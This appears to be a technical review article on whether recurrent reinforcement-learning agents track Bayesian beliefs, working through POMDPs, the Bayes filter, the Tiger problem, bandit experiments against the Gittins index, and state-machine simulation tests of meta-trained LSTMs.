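# Do recurrent reinforcement-learning agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule?

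## Partial observability, beliefs and recurrent memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, by rewarding good results instead of showing it what to do. Often the agent cannot observe everything that matters to its choice. A card player cannot see the other hands, and a robot's camera does not show what is around the corner. Probability theory offers a way to handle this, which is to keep a probability for every state the world might be in and revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Engineers can build an agent that follows this method exactly. More often they give the agent a recurrent neural network, which has a memory that carries over from one moment to the next, and train it for reward alone. The network is not explicitly trained to compute probabilities, so experiments are needed to find out whether it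 learns to do so anyway. These experiments rely on a theory from the 1960s.

The theory's basic object is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from six parts:

- S, the set of environment states, meaning the true situations the environment can be in;
- A, the set of actions;
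- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of observations;
- O(o | s′), the probability of observation o when the new state is s′.

At each step the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward and an observation. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In an ordinary Markov decision process the agent sees the environment state, so the last two parts are not needed. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compared the ordinary process to a frog jumping between lily pads, and the partially observable one to the same frog in fog.

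Partial observability is common. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of the video game Pong, where one frame shows the ball's position but not which way it is moving. The hidden part of the environment state may also stay fixed throughout an episode (one run of the task), like the odds on a slot machine. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one agent on many tasks so that it adapts to a new one through its memory, is a POMDP of this sort because the agent cannot observe which task it has been given.

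An agent that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. To do better, it needs its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The history grows at every step, so it is useful to summarize it. One such summary is the belief, written b(s), which is the exact probability of each environment state s given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth. If the robot kept only its single best guess, it would lose this uncertainty and have no reason to stop and read a sign on the wall.

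### The Bayes filter

No agent has to recompute its belief from the full history at every step. The old belief, the last action and the new observation are enough, and the rule that combines them is the Bayes filter:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum is the prediction. It takes the probability in each old state s and moves it to wherever action a might lead. The factor O(o | s′) is the update, which favours the states that make the actual observation likely. The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities add up to one, so people often leave it out and write that b′(s′) is proportional to the rest. (In some problems the observation depends on the action as well as on the state, and O then takes a as a further argument.)

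Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the two steps with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. The action "east" moves the agent one square east with probability 0.9 and one square west with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of one third in each of the three non-goal squares and goes east. Prediction gives 0.067 for the first square, 0.300 for the second, 0.333 for the goal and 0.300 for the fourth. The agent then observes that it is not at the goal. The update sets the goal's probability to zero and rescales the others to sum to one, which gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. A second move east, again without reaching the goal, gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The probabilities of the first two squares never fall to zero, because any move may have gone west.

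### The Tiger problem

The same paper contains a small example that researchers still use as a test. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

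Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing here and the update does all the work. The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. After one growl from the left, the new belief is

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and after a second it is

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.970.

If b is the belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100.

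| Growls so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | +9.4 |
| left, right | 0.5 | −45 |

After one growl the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening a door still has a negative expected reward, because the penalty for a mistake is ten times the reward for a success. With one step left, listening is worth −1, and opening a door is better only if the agent is more than 90% sure. With two steps left, the best first action is to listen, whatever the belief. If the agent opened a door first, it would have no information about where the new tiger was on its last step. It therefore loses nothing by listening first and opening later, and the extra growl may prevent a mistake. A good policy takes the belief as input, but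 its choice of action also depends on the rewards and the time left.

When the game goes on indefinitely, with a discount on later rewards, the optimal policy is to listen until one side has growled twice more than the other. Only the lead matters, because each growl multiplies the odds for its own side by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and a growl from the other side cancels it exactly. With a listening accuracy of 65% instead of 85%, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal agent waits for a lead of five, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.96. (An agent with too high an estimate of its own hearing would open too soon, even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.)

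### Why the belief is enough, and when less will do

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps everything the task needs. The belief is a sufficient statistic. If two different histories lead to the same belief b, the expected reward for any action a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) after both. The probability of each possible next observation is also the same, because it is the denominator of the Bayes filter, which depends on the past only through b. The next belief depends only on b, a and the observation o, so it is the same too, and the argument repeats at every later step. Any plan therefore has the same expected return after either history, and an agent gains nothing by remembering which one occurred.

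The belief can thus stand in for the state, and the POMDP becomes an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman credit Åström with showing that this process is Markov (*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, citing Åström's 1965 paper *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*). Monahan credits Charlotte Striebel, in a survey, with proving at about the same time that the belief is sufficient in a wide class of control problems. According to Kara and Yüksel's *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, the result is now standard for finite-horizon problems and for a large class of discounted infinite-horizon problems.

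All of this assumes that the filter has the right T, the right O and the right starting belief. Cassandra and colleagues explain that an agent in the converted problem cannot gain reward by fooling itself. It does seem to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state, but the filter's construction ties that belief to the evidence. This protection weakens if the filter's model of the environment is inaccurate. A wrong starting belief is sometimes harmless. Kara and Yüksel review conditions on the transitions and the sensor under which a filter with a wrong starting belief converges to the correct filter, provided that it did not begin by ruling out anything possible.

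An agent's belief is sufficient for choosing optimal actions, but storing it is not always necessary. The optimal Tiger agent above needs no probabilities, only a counter with five positions, from two ahead on the left to two ahead on the right. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a machine a plan graph. The agent keeps track of its current node, takes the action attached to it, and follows the arrow for whatever it observes next. In the Tiger problem, someone who knows the listening accuracy can still translate each position of the counter into a belief (0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.97). Cassandra and colleagues give a case in which no such translation exists. Their agent moves about a four-by-four grid of squares that all look alike except for the goal in the lower right-hand corner. Its optimal policy is to alternate between moving down and moving right until it arrives. This policy needs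 only two nodes, and the correct belief is different on each visit to the "down" node, so the agent acts optimally even though its memory does not contain the belief.

A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps only what the task needs. In the grid, the belief is far from minimal, and in larger problems an agent usually cannot compute it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) give two reasons for this in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. Computing the belief requires the true T and O, which a learning agent does not have, and even with them the calculation is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous.

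### Recurrent policies

A recurrent policy does not require T or O. It keeps a memory state h, a vector that most papers call the hidden state. At every step, it applies the same function to the old memory state, the last action and the new observation to compute the new memory state. A second function maps the memory state to an action. Training adjusts the weights of both functions to raise the reward. The usual designs are the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), in which internal gates control how much of the old memory each step overwrites.

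Hausknecht and Stone put an LSTM layer into the Deep Q-Network, a game-playing agent whose input had been the last four frames of the game. Their version received one frame at a time. They then blanked out the screen at random half of the time, and it still played Pong well, so it must have been combining frames in its memory to follow the ball. They cite earlier uses of recurrent memory for such problems, including Bram Bakker's 2001 work on a corridor task and a pole-balancing task.

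Lambrechts and colleagues set the memory's update rule beside the Bayes filter:

h′ = u(h, a, o)

b′ = f(b, a, o)

The Bayes filter f and the network's function u have the same form, since each takes an old summary, an action and an observation, and returns a new summary. The belief is sufficient for choosing the best action, so f would be a good function for u to learn. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) makes the more general point that if any summary of the history determines the probabilities of the environment states, then that summary, the action and the next observation determine the new probabilities, and that a recurrent network can work this way. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) say the standard interpretation of recurrent memory is that it tracks a belief, but they argue that it needs to track only the part of the belief on which the best action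 depends.

Lambrechts and colleagues offer the parallel as a reason to look for beliefs in the memory. It can be no more than that, because every recurrent network has an update of this form, including one that only counts time steps. Suppose a Tiger agent's memory state is a single number h that starts at zero, and each growl is an observation o, equal to +1 on the left and −1 on the right. If the agent uses the rule h′ = h + o and opens a door when h reaches 2 or −2, its memory is the optimal counter, and h is proportional to the logarithm of the odds. If it instead uses h′ = 0.5h + o and opens a door at 1.5 or −1.5, its memory is leaky, and older growls count for less. Both agents open a door after two matching growls at the start, so they act identically in about three episodes out of four. After left, right, left, left, their actions differ. The counter is at 2 and its agent opens the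 right-hand door, while the leaky memory is at 1.375 and its agent keeps listening.

There is also evidence that a recurrent memory can be useful without a learned update. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave agents a recurrent memory with random weights, froze those weights, and trained only the layers around it. On a wide range of POMDPs, these agents roughly matched agents with fully trained memories, with modest losses on a few tasks, and they could recall information over hundreds of steps. The finding has limits, since the paper also mentions earlier work in which agents with frozen memories failed at tasks that required counting. Where it does hold, reward has not taught the memory's own update to be a Bayes filter. The agents may still infer something like a belief, but then the trained layers do a good part of the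 inference.

### Four meanings of "Bayesian updating"

The statement that a recurrent agent "does Bayesian updating" can mean at least four things, and an agent may satisfy one without the others.

*The behaviour claim* is that the agent acts like a Bayes-optimal agent, meaning one with the highest expected return given the true distribution over tasks and environment states. It is the only one of the four claims that training on reward directly optimises for, since maximising expected return perfectly would make it true by definition. It doesn't specify how the memory is organised. The grid agent with two nodes fully satisfies the claim, and the leaky Tiger agent comes close.

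*The content claim* is that the memory state contains the belief, meaning that some function g recovers b from h after every history. Researchers usually test it by decoding, which means fitting a separate model to predict the belief from the memory state. A memory can easily satisfy the claim by accident. One that stored the whole history would pass, because the belief is a function of the history. Even the leaky memory passes in principle. It is 1 or −1 after one growl and ±0.5 or ±1.5 after two, and every sequence of growls leaves it at a different value. A flexible enough decoder could therefore work out the belief from h, but the decoder would then be doing the Bayesian inference.

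*The update claim* is that the memory changes as the belief changes. One step of the network followed by g should give the same answer as g followed by one step of the Bayes filter:

g(u(h, a, o)) = f(g(h), a, o)

This equation holds automatically if g is exact after every history, but it needs checking with the approximate decoders used in real experiments. A stricter version also requires that histories with the same belief lead to memory states that are interchangeable from then on. The leaky agent fails this requirement. A growl on the left followed by one on the right leads to a belief of 0.5, as does the reverse order, but the agent's memory ends at −0.5 in the first case and +0.5 in the second. After two more growls, both on the left, the agent keeps listening in the first case and opens a door in the second, although the correct belief is 0.970 in both.

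*The use claim* is that the agent's actions depend on the belief in its memory. A network can carry information that its output layer does not use, and decoding will not reveal this. The direct test is to change the memory and see whether the actions change. Changing the Tiger counter from 1 to 2 without a growl makes the agent open the right-hand door. If the use claim is true of a trained network, altering only the decoded belief should shift its actions towards those that suit the new belief.

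## Bandit agents compared with the exact Bayesian solution

A bandit problem is a row of slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. At each step the agent pulls one lever, or "arm", and sees the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible before the episode ends. If every reward is either 1 or 0, the counts of successes and failures on each arm completely determine the belief. Researchers can therefore work out what a Bayesian agent would do and compare a trained network with it.

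In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that a network with a memory, trained on many tasks from a fixed distribution, will come to act as if it applied Bayes' rule, although the rule is not part of the training. They start with a network that predicts observations, where the argument is simplest, and then extend the argument to agents that act.

### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

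Let θ be the task, such as a coin with a particular bias, and let P(θ) be the distribution that supplies the training tasks. Each task produces a sequence of observations τ with probability P(τ | θ). Before every observation, the network outputs a probability for each possible outcome. Multiplying together the probabilities it gave to the outcomes that occurred gives π(τ), and the log loss for the episode is −log π(τ), which is small when the network gave those outcomes high probability. Training lowers the average loss over tasks and sequences:

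L(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) · [−log π(τ)]

The network never observes θ, so the loss in brackets is the same whichever task produced the sequence. The sum over tasks can therefore come first:

L(π) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), with P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ)

Here P(τ) is the probability of the sequence averaged over all the tasks. The new expression is the cross-entropy between P and π, and it splits into two terms:

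L(π) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ) + Σ_τ P(τ) log [P(τ) / π(τ)]

The first term does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π is from P. It is zero if π equals P and positive otherwise, so the best predictor has π(τ) = P(τ) for every sequence.

To get the prediction for a single step, divide the probability of the sequence up to that step by the probability of the same sequence without its last observation. Writing x_<t for everything observed before step t, the result is

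P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

This is a weighted average of the predictions for each task. The weights P(θ | x_<t) are the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the tasks given the history so far. The average is the posterior predictive distribution, which a network must output to reach the lowest possible log loss.

Suppose each episode uses a new coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the posterior predictive probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After two heads and one tail, it is 3/5, below the observed frequency of 2/3, because the uniform prior pulls the estimate towards one half.

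Counting training episodes gives the same answer without using Bayes' rule. Out of 60,000 episodes, about 5,000 begin with heads, heads, tails. Coins that favour heads are over-represented in this group, and about 3,000 of the 5,000 episodes continue with another head. If the network outputs a probability q of heads after this history, its average loss on the next toss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. (With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.673 there and 0.683 at q = 2/3.) Picking a coin and then tossing it is enough to produce the right proportions. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule", and the network only has to fit them.

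### From prediction to reward

In a bandit task, the network outputs actions, and training raises the average return instead of lowering a log loss. The network still cannot see the task θ, so its choice can depend only on the history h. Among training episodes that reach h, the tasks occur in the proportions P(θ | h), as before. The agent chose its past actions without seeing θ, so those choices add no evidence about θ beyond the rewards that followed.

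The highest expected return from pulling arm a after history h is therefore

Q(h, a) = Σ_r P(r | h, a) · [r + γ · max_a′ Q(h′, a′)]

where γ is the discount factor, h′ is the history with the new action and reward added, and P(r | h, a) is the posterior predictive distribution of the reward. After the last pull, Q is zero. A policy that maximises the average return over tasks must choose an action with the highest Q after every history it can reach, and so it is Bayes-optimal.

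Because the formula includes later rewards, it gives information a value. Suppose an agent has two arms with uniform priors and two pulls left, with no discounting. The first arm has paid once and failed once, and the second is untried, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 on the next pull. If the agent starts with the first arm, a success raises that arm's expected payoff to 0.6, and after a failure the agent switches to the second arm at 0.5. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05. If it starts with the second arm, a success raises that arm's expected payoff to 2/3, and after a failure it switches to the first arm at 0.5, for an expected total of about 1.083. The Bayes-optimal agent starts with the untried arm because a single result changes its belief about that arm more.

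Maximizing reward requires less memory than minimizing log loss. A perfect predictor must distinguish any two histories that call for different predictions, but a perfect bandit agent only needs to distinguish histories that call for different actions, now or later. Reward is also harder to train on, because a predictor sees the correct outcome after every guess, while a bandit agent is never told which action would have been best. Ortega and colleagues explain that training must therefore improve the policy and estimate the consequences of actions at the same time.

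### What the argument assumes

All of this applies to a network that has minimized its loss or maximized its return, which a real network may never do. Its architecture must be able to represent the optimal rule, with enough memory for the sufficient statistics, and training must then find that rule. Ortega and colleagues call the second requirement "a very strong assumption" and expect the difficulty to depend on the network, the training method and the tasks. In the worst case, where no two histories are equivalent, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with episode length.

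By the same argument, the prior is the distribution the training tasks came from. If the training coins mostly favour tails, with biases following a Beta(1, 5) distribution, the correct answer after two heads and one tail is 1/3 instead of 3/5. A perfectly trained network would give that answer even if it were later tested on coins of every bias, because it would still be updating correctly, but from a prior that no longer fitted. The argument does not apply to histories that never came up in training, including those from longer episodes. For these, the result depends on how the network generalises.

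The argument also doesn't settle how the memory is organised. Ortega and colleagues describe a trained recurrent network as a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them as inputs arrive and for producing outputs. The smallest machine that predicts the coin perfectly has one state for each pair of heads and tails counts, so heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same state. After 20 tosses it can be in any of 21 states, although there are more than a million possible sequences. The researchers trained a small LSTM on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions, where they formed a lattice that closely resembled the smallest machine. But they noted that merging equivalent histories does not lower the loss, and that in practice networks often keep them separate.

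### The Gittins index and the first recurrent bandit agents

Computing Q directly takes a lot of computation, because Q depends on the beliefs about all the arms at once. In 1979 John Gittins found a shortcut in which the agent calculates one number for each arm, now called the Gittins index, from that arm's record alone and pulls the arm with the highest index. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as a table lookup. The agent looks up the entry for how many times it has pulled an arm and how many times the arm has paid out, and the entry combines the expected payoff with the value of the information from another pull. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) mentions another interpretation, in which the index is the price per round that a rational learner would pay to keep playing the arm, with the right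 to stop at any time.

The index is exactly Bayes-optimal when play continues forever and rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step. Lattimore points out that this guarantee does not hold for games of fixed length, where counter-examples have long been known, although his results for two arms support the finite-horizon version as an approximation. In experiments with short episodes, the "exact" bandit baseline therefore closely approximates the Bayes-optimal agent.

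Two groups compared recurrent agents with this baseline before Ortega and colleagues published their argument. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained GRU agents on bandits whose arms had success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some of the agents' average total rewards are below, next to those of random play and Thompson sampling, which draws a success probability for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest sampled probability.

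| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Recurrent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the shorter games, the recurrent agent scored slightly more than the Gittins index strategy. An agent can outscore an optimal strategy only by chance, but the Gittins strategy was not exactly optimal here, because Duan and colleagues used approximate index values and the games had a fixed end. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent scored clearly less than the Gittins strategy. To find out why, the researchers trained the same architecture to imitate the strategy's choices, and this network did as well as the strategy. The architecture could therefore represent a near-optimal rule, but training on reward had not found it.

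Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small LSTM agent on two-armed bandits with 100 pulls per episode. They measured regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. Their agent's regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and higher than that of the Gittins strategy. Both experiments compared only performance, so they provide evidence about the behaviour claim but little about what the memory held.

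### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran the first systematic test of the networks' memory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. The DeepMind group, which included Ortega, tested both claims of the 2019 account, that trained networks behave like Bayes-optimal agents and that they do so by tracking sufficient statistics in memory.

They chose 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks, in which the network forecast coin tosses, outcomes with three possible values, or numbers from an exponential or Gaussian distribution. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with payoffs of 1 or nothing and two with Gaussian payoffs. Every episode lasted 20 steps and began with a new task from the prior. In the bandits the discount factor was 0.95, and the baseline was the Gittins strategy. (Since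 the episodes had a fixed length, Lattimore's caution applies here too.)

Each network had an LSTM layer between two ordinary layers. Every layer had 32 units in the prediction networks and 256 in the bandit agents. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, so the memory states had 64 and 512 numbers. The prediction networks trained on log loss for 10 million steps, and the bandit agents trained on reward for 100 million, with a small bonus for varying their choices. The researchers trained ten networks for each task, starting from different random weights. Only the four bandit tasks involve learning from reward, so most of the paper's evidence concerns predictors.

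On the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the Bayesian predictor the same observations and summed the KL divergence between their predictions over the 20 steps. On the bandit tasks they compared total reward, because several different policies can be optimal and comparing individual choices would penalise differences that do not affect reward. Averaged over 500 episodes, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian agents on both measures. The bandit networks may still have chosen differently from the Bayesian agents when two arms looked about equally good, since either choice would earn almost the same reward.

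The ten training runs differed early on, then converged on the Bayesian behaviour in much the same way, learning different parts of the episode at different times. To see how the networks generalised, the researchers also ran them for 30 steps, ten more than in training. In the illustrative episodes, the networks still matched the Bayesian behaviour. The researchers also trained networks without recurrent memory, which saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. A window as long as the episode nearly made up the difference on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off before that.

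### State-machine simulation

Equal behaviour is compatible with very different memories, so Mikulik and colleagues borrowed a test from theoretical computer science. They treated the network and the Bayesian agent as two state machines. The Bayesian agent's states are its sufficient statistics, such as the counts for each arm, and the network's are its memory states. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ translates every state of N into a state of M and meets two conditions:

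- *Transitions:* if an input takes N from one state to another, the same input takes M from the translation of the first state to the translation of the second.
- *Outputs:* for any input, N in a given state produces the same output as M in the translated state.

Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other, but simulation can also work in only one direction. For example, a counter might store the numbers of heads and tails while a recorder stores the whole sequence of tosses, with both outputting the correct Bayesian prediction. The counter simulates the recorder because every recorded sequence translates into a pair of counts, and the translation stays correct after each new toss. The recorder doesn't simulate the counter because the counter's state "two heads, one tail" would need a single translation, but the recorder may be in any of three states, depending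 on when the tail came. Although the two machines behave identically, this failure shows that the recorder keeps the order of the tosses, which the counter discards.

Exact agreement is an unrealistic standard for a neural network whose memory state can take continuous values, so the researchers tested for approximate agreement in the following steps.

1. Feed both agents the same history. For the bandits, they let the trained network play and gave its actions and rewards to the Bayesian agent as well.
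2. Compress the network's memory state to as many dimensions as the Bayesian statistics have, between two and four. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the memory varies most. After training, these few directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance, depending on the task.
3. Train a separate network to act as φ on 500 episodes, and test it on 500 others.
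4. Measure the *state dissimilarity*, which is the mean squared error between the translated states and the states that the second agent was actually in.
5. Measure the *output dissimilarity*, which is the difference between what the first agent outputs from its own state and what the second outputs from the translated state. It uses the same measures as the comparison of behaviour.

They did this in both directions. From the network to the Bayesian agent, φ turns a memory state into an estimate of the counts, and they tested whether the Bayesian agent, given those counts, would give the same output as the network. In the other direction, φ turns the counts into a memory state, which they put into the network before reading its output. They had kept only a few dimensions of the memory, so they filled in the others with their average values.

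Both dissimilarities were almost negligible after training when mapping from the network to the Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent therefore simulates the network well, and the network's memory contains what is needed to recover the sufficient statistics. In the opposite direction, the state dissimilarity was again low in almost all cases, but networks with transplanted memory states sometimes gave noticeably different outputs from the Bayesian agent. These are early results on small problems. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, have since retested conventional recurrent agents on more tasks and again found that the recurrent memory is not a minimal belief.

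### Why the match is better in one direction

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks retain details of the history that the Bayesian agent discards, such as the order of observations. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads carry the same evidence about a coin, so the Bayesian agent ends up in the same state after both, but the network may end up in two different memory states. In that case, no function φ can translate Bayesian states into network states, because it would have to map one Bayesian state to two network states. The network's summary of the history would be sufficient but not minimal. The researchers did not find this surprising, since training rewards good outputs and not a compact memory. Forcing the memory to be too compact could leave the network unable to represent all the states that the task requires.

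A non-minimal memory can be harmless. The recorder is an extreme case, and its predictions are perfect. But the separate storage could also mean that the network has not fully learned that order is irrelevant. The leaky memory in the Tiger problem had this flaw, and it led to different actions after histories with the same belief. Mikulik and colleagues mention such incomplete learning as one possible cause. It can have had only a limited effect on the training tasks, because the agents' behaviour there closely matched the Bayesian solution.

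However, the size of the output dissimilarity is hard to interpret. If heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have different memory states, a φ trained to minimise squared error will output roughly their average, a state the network may never enter on its own. Setting the remaining dimensions to their averages moves the memory even further from the states the network actually reaches. The network could give an odd output there and still give the right one at each of its real memory states. The failed simulation is therefore good evidence that the two machines differ, but only weakly suggests that the network predicts or acts badly.

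In the successful direction, a low state dissimilarity alone is weak evidence that training taught the network to track a belief. A recorder easily achieves one, and the researchers found that even untrained networks often did on the bandits. They attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which random connections in a large network give almost every history its own memory state, from which φ can compute the counts. A low output dissimilarity adds some evidence, because it also requires the trained network's outputs to agree with those of the Bayesian agent.

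### How far the results reach

In the public NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, the first reviewer judged the empirical results solid but objected to the conclusions. The submitted abstract had said the results suggest that memory-based meta-learning "is a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, even on tasks that nobody can solve exactly. The reviewer argued that success on a two-armed bandit after 100 million trials is no evidence for this, because the optimal value function of such a bandit is smooth and simple, whereas in chess or Go choosing a move is difficult even when the situation is known. The reviewer called the amount of training "eye-watering" and thought it perhaps the most surprising result in the paper. The published abstract says more cautiously that the method "might serve as" a general technique.

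Some arithmetic supports the objection. An agent in a 20-step bandit with payoffs of 1 or 0 can face only 8,855 combinations of successes and failures before its last pull. If a training step is one pull, as the reviewer assumes, 100 million steps average more than 11,000 per combination. That much training could teach a network a good response to each belief almost separately, which would be impossible in a large environment.

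The experiment does show that training on reward can produce generalisation across histories in a small problem. There are about 275 billion possible histories before the last pull, and the agent trained for 100 million steps, or five million episodes, so it can have encountered only a tiny fraction of them. To earn as much as the Gittins strategy on new episodes, it had to treat many unfamiliar histories like familiar ones with similar evidence.

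Another reviewer asked why anyone would expect these networks not to be Bayes-optimal on such simple tasks, and wanted experiments that could distinguish Bayesian updating from specific alternatives. The reviewer also suspected that the failed direction of the simulation reflected accidental patterns in the training data. If so, the networks might diverge from the Bayesian agent on tasks outside the training distribution, which the paper did not test. (Running the networks for ten extra steps tests longer episodes, but the tasks still come from the same prior.) A third reviewer doubted the structural result because φ was itself a flexible neural network and could have been performing much of the computation. This reviewer asked for a comparison with agents that have little or no memory, and was satisfied after the authors' reply. The published appendix includes such agents but reports only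 their performance, not a simulation test. In the NeurIPS meta-review, the area chair accepted the paper but doubted that analytically solvable tasks resemble "problems of real significance".

Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They needed tasks with a known optimal solution, which most complex tasks lack. Their conclusion applies if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and they say either condition may fail in harder cases. They leave the question of what a network learns when it falls short of the optimum to further study. They believe simulation could still be useful there, since it can compare any two agents, even if neither is Bayes-optimal. The main obstacle they foresee is generating enough histories to cover a large part of what an agent might experience.

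### Replacing the memory with the answer

In a smaller experiment, Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, asked what information a recurrent agent carries from one attempt at a task to the next. They trained an ordinary agent that kept its memory throughout, and a second agent whose memory they reset after each attempt but which they told, from the second attempt on, which task it was facing. They reasoned that if the two agents behaved alike, the first agent's memory must be serving as a belief about the task.

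In Alver and Precup's bandit, one of two arms always paid 1 and the other never paid. Both agents guessed on the first pull and chose the paying arm on the other nine, for an average reward of 9.5 out of 10. In a second environment, the goal was at one end of a corridor, and the agents had two attempts to reach it. Both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second. Their learning curves, averaged over 20 training runs in each environment, were also similar. Alver and Precup took the results as confirmation that recurrent memory acts as a belief.

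The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the memory records which task the agent is in. A single pull of either arm reveals everything about the bandit, and so does finding the goal in the corridor. The belief therefore goes from one half to certainty in one step. The agent never has to weigh conflicting evidence or hold a probability such as 0.85, so a memory that stored only "left" or "right" would pass the same test.

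Alver and Precup also use the idea of a belief to explain some failures that other researchers had reported. For example, a recurrent agent that had learned to run forwards with a simulated four-legged robot could not then run backwards. They argue that this is to be expected because running backwards was not among the training tasks and the agent could not form a correct belief about it. In Bayesian terms, if the prior gives a task zero probability, no evidence can raise it. The failure fits that account, but an agent that had simply never practised running backwards would fail in the same way.

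## Maze and mountain agents: how much of the belief is in memory

In a bandit task, the hidden part of the environment state stays fixed, so a Bayesian agent only has to weigh evidence. An agent that moves around must also adjust its belief to account for each move, which is the prediction step of the Bayes filter. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent agents to walk through mazes and over a mountain. They estimated how many bits of information the memory state held about the exact belief, whereas Mikulik and colleagues had tested whether one machine could simulate another.

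### Learning values from histories

The agents learned by deep recurrent Q-learning, the method Hausknecht and Stone had used for Pong. The network reads the history one step at a time and outputs a value for every available action, an estimate of the highest expected return Q. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Training compares the value of the action taken with a target,

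r + γ · max Q(next history, next action)

where r is the reward that followed, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. Because each target contains the network's own estimate for the next step, knowledge of a reward at the end of an episode gradually spreads back to the beginning. During training, the agents took an exploratory action on about one step in five.

Lambrechts and colleagues compared five kinds of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit (MGU), and two "bistable" cells designed for long-lasting memory, the BRC and nBRC. They trained each kind four times in each environment.

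### Mutual information and how to estimate it

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a memory state h and a belief b, it is

I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) · log₂ [p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b))]

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous quantities. It is zero if the two are independent, and a memory that settles a fifty-fifty question holds one bit about it. When the possible beliefs are discrete, the information cannot exceed the entropy of the belief, which is the number of bits needed on average to specify it. The probabilities depend on which histories the agent encounters, and so on its policy as well as its memory.

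Nobody can tabulate these probabilities for a memory state made of dozens of continuous numbers, so the researchers used the mutual information neural estimator (MINE).

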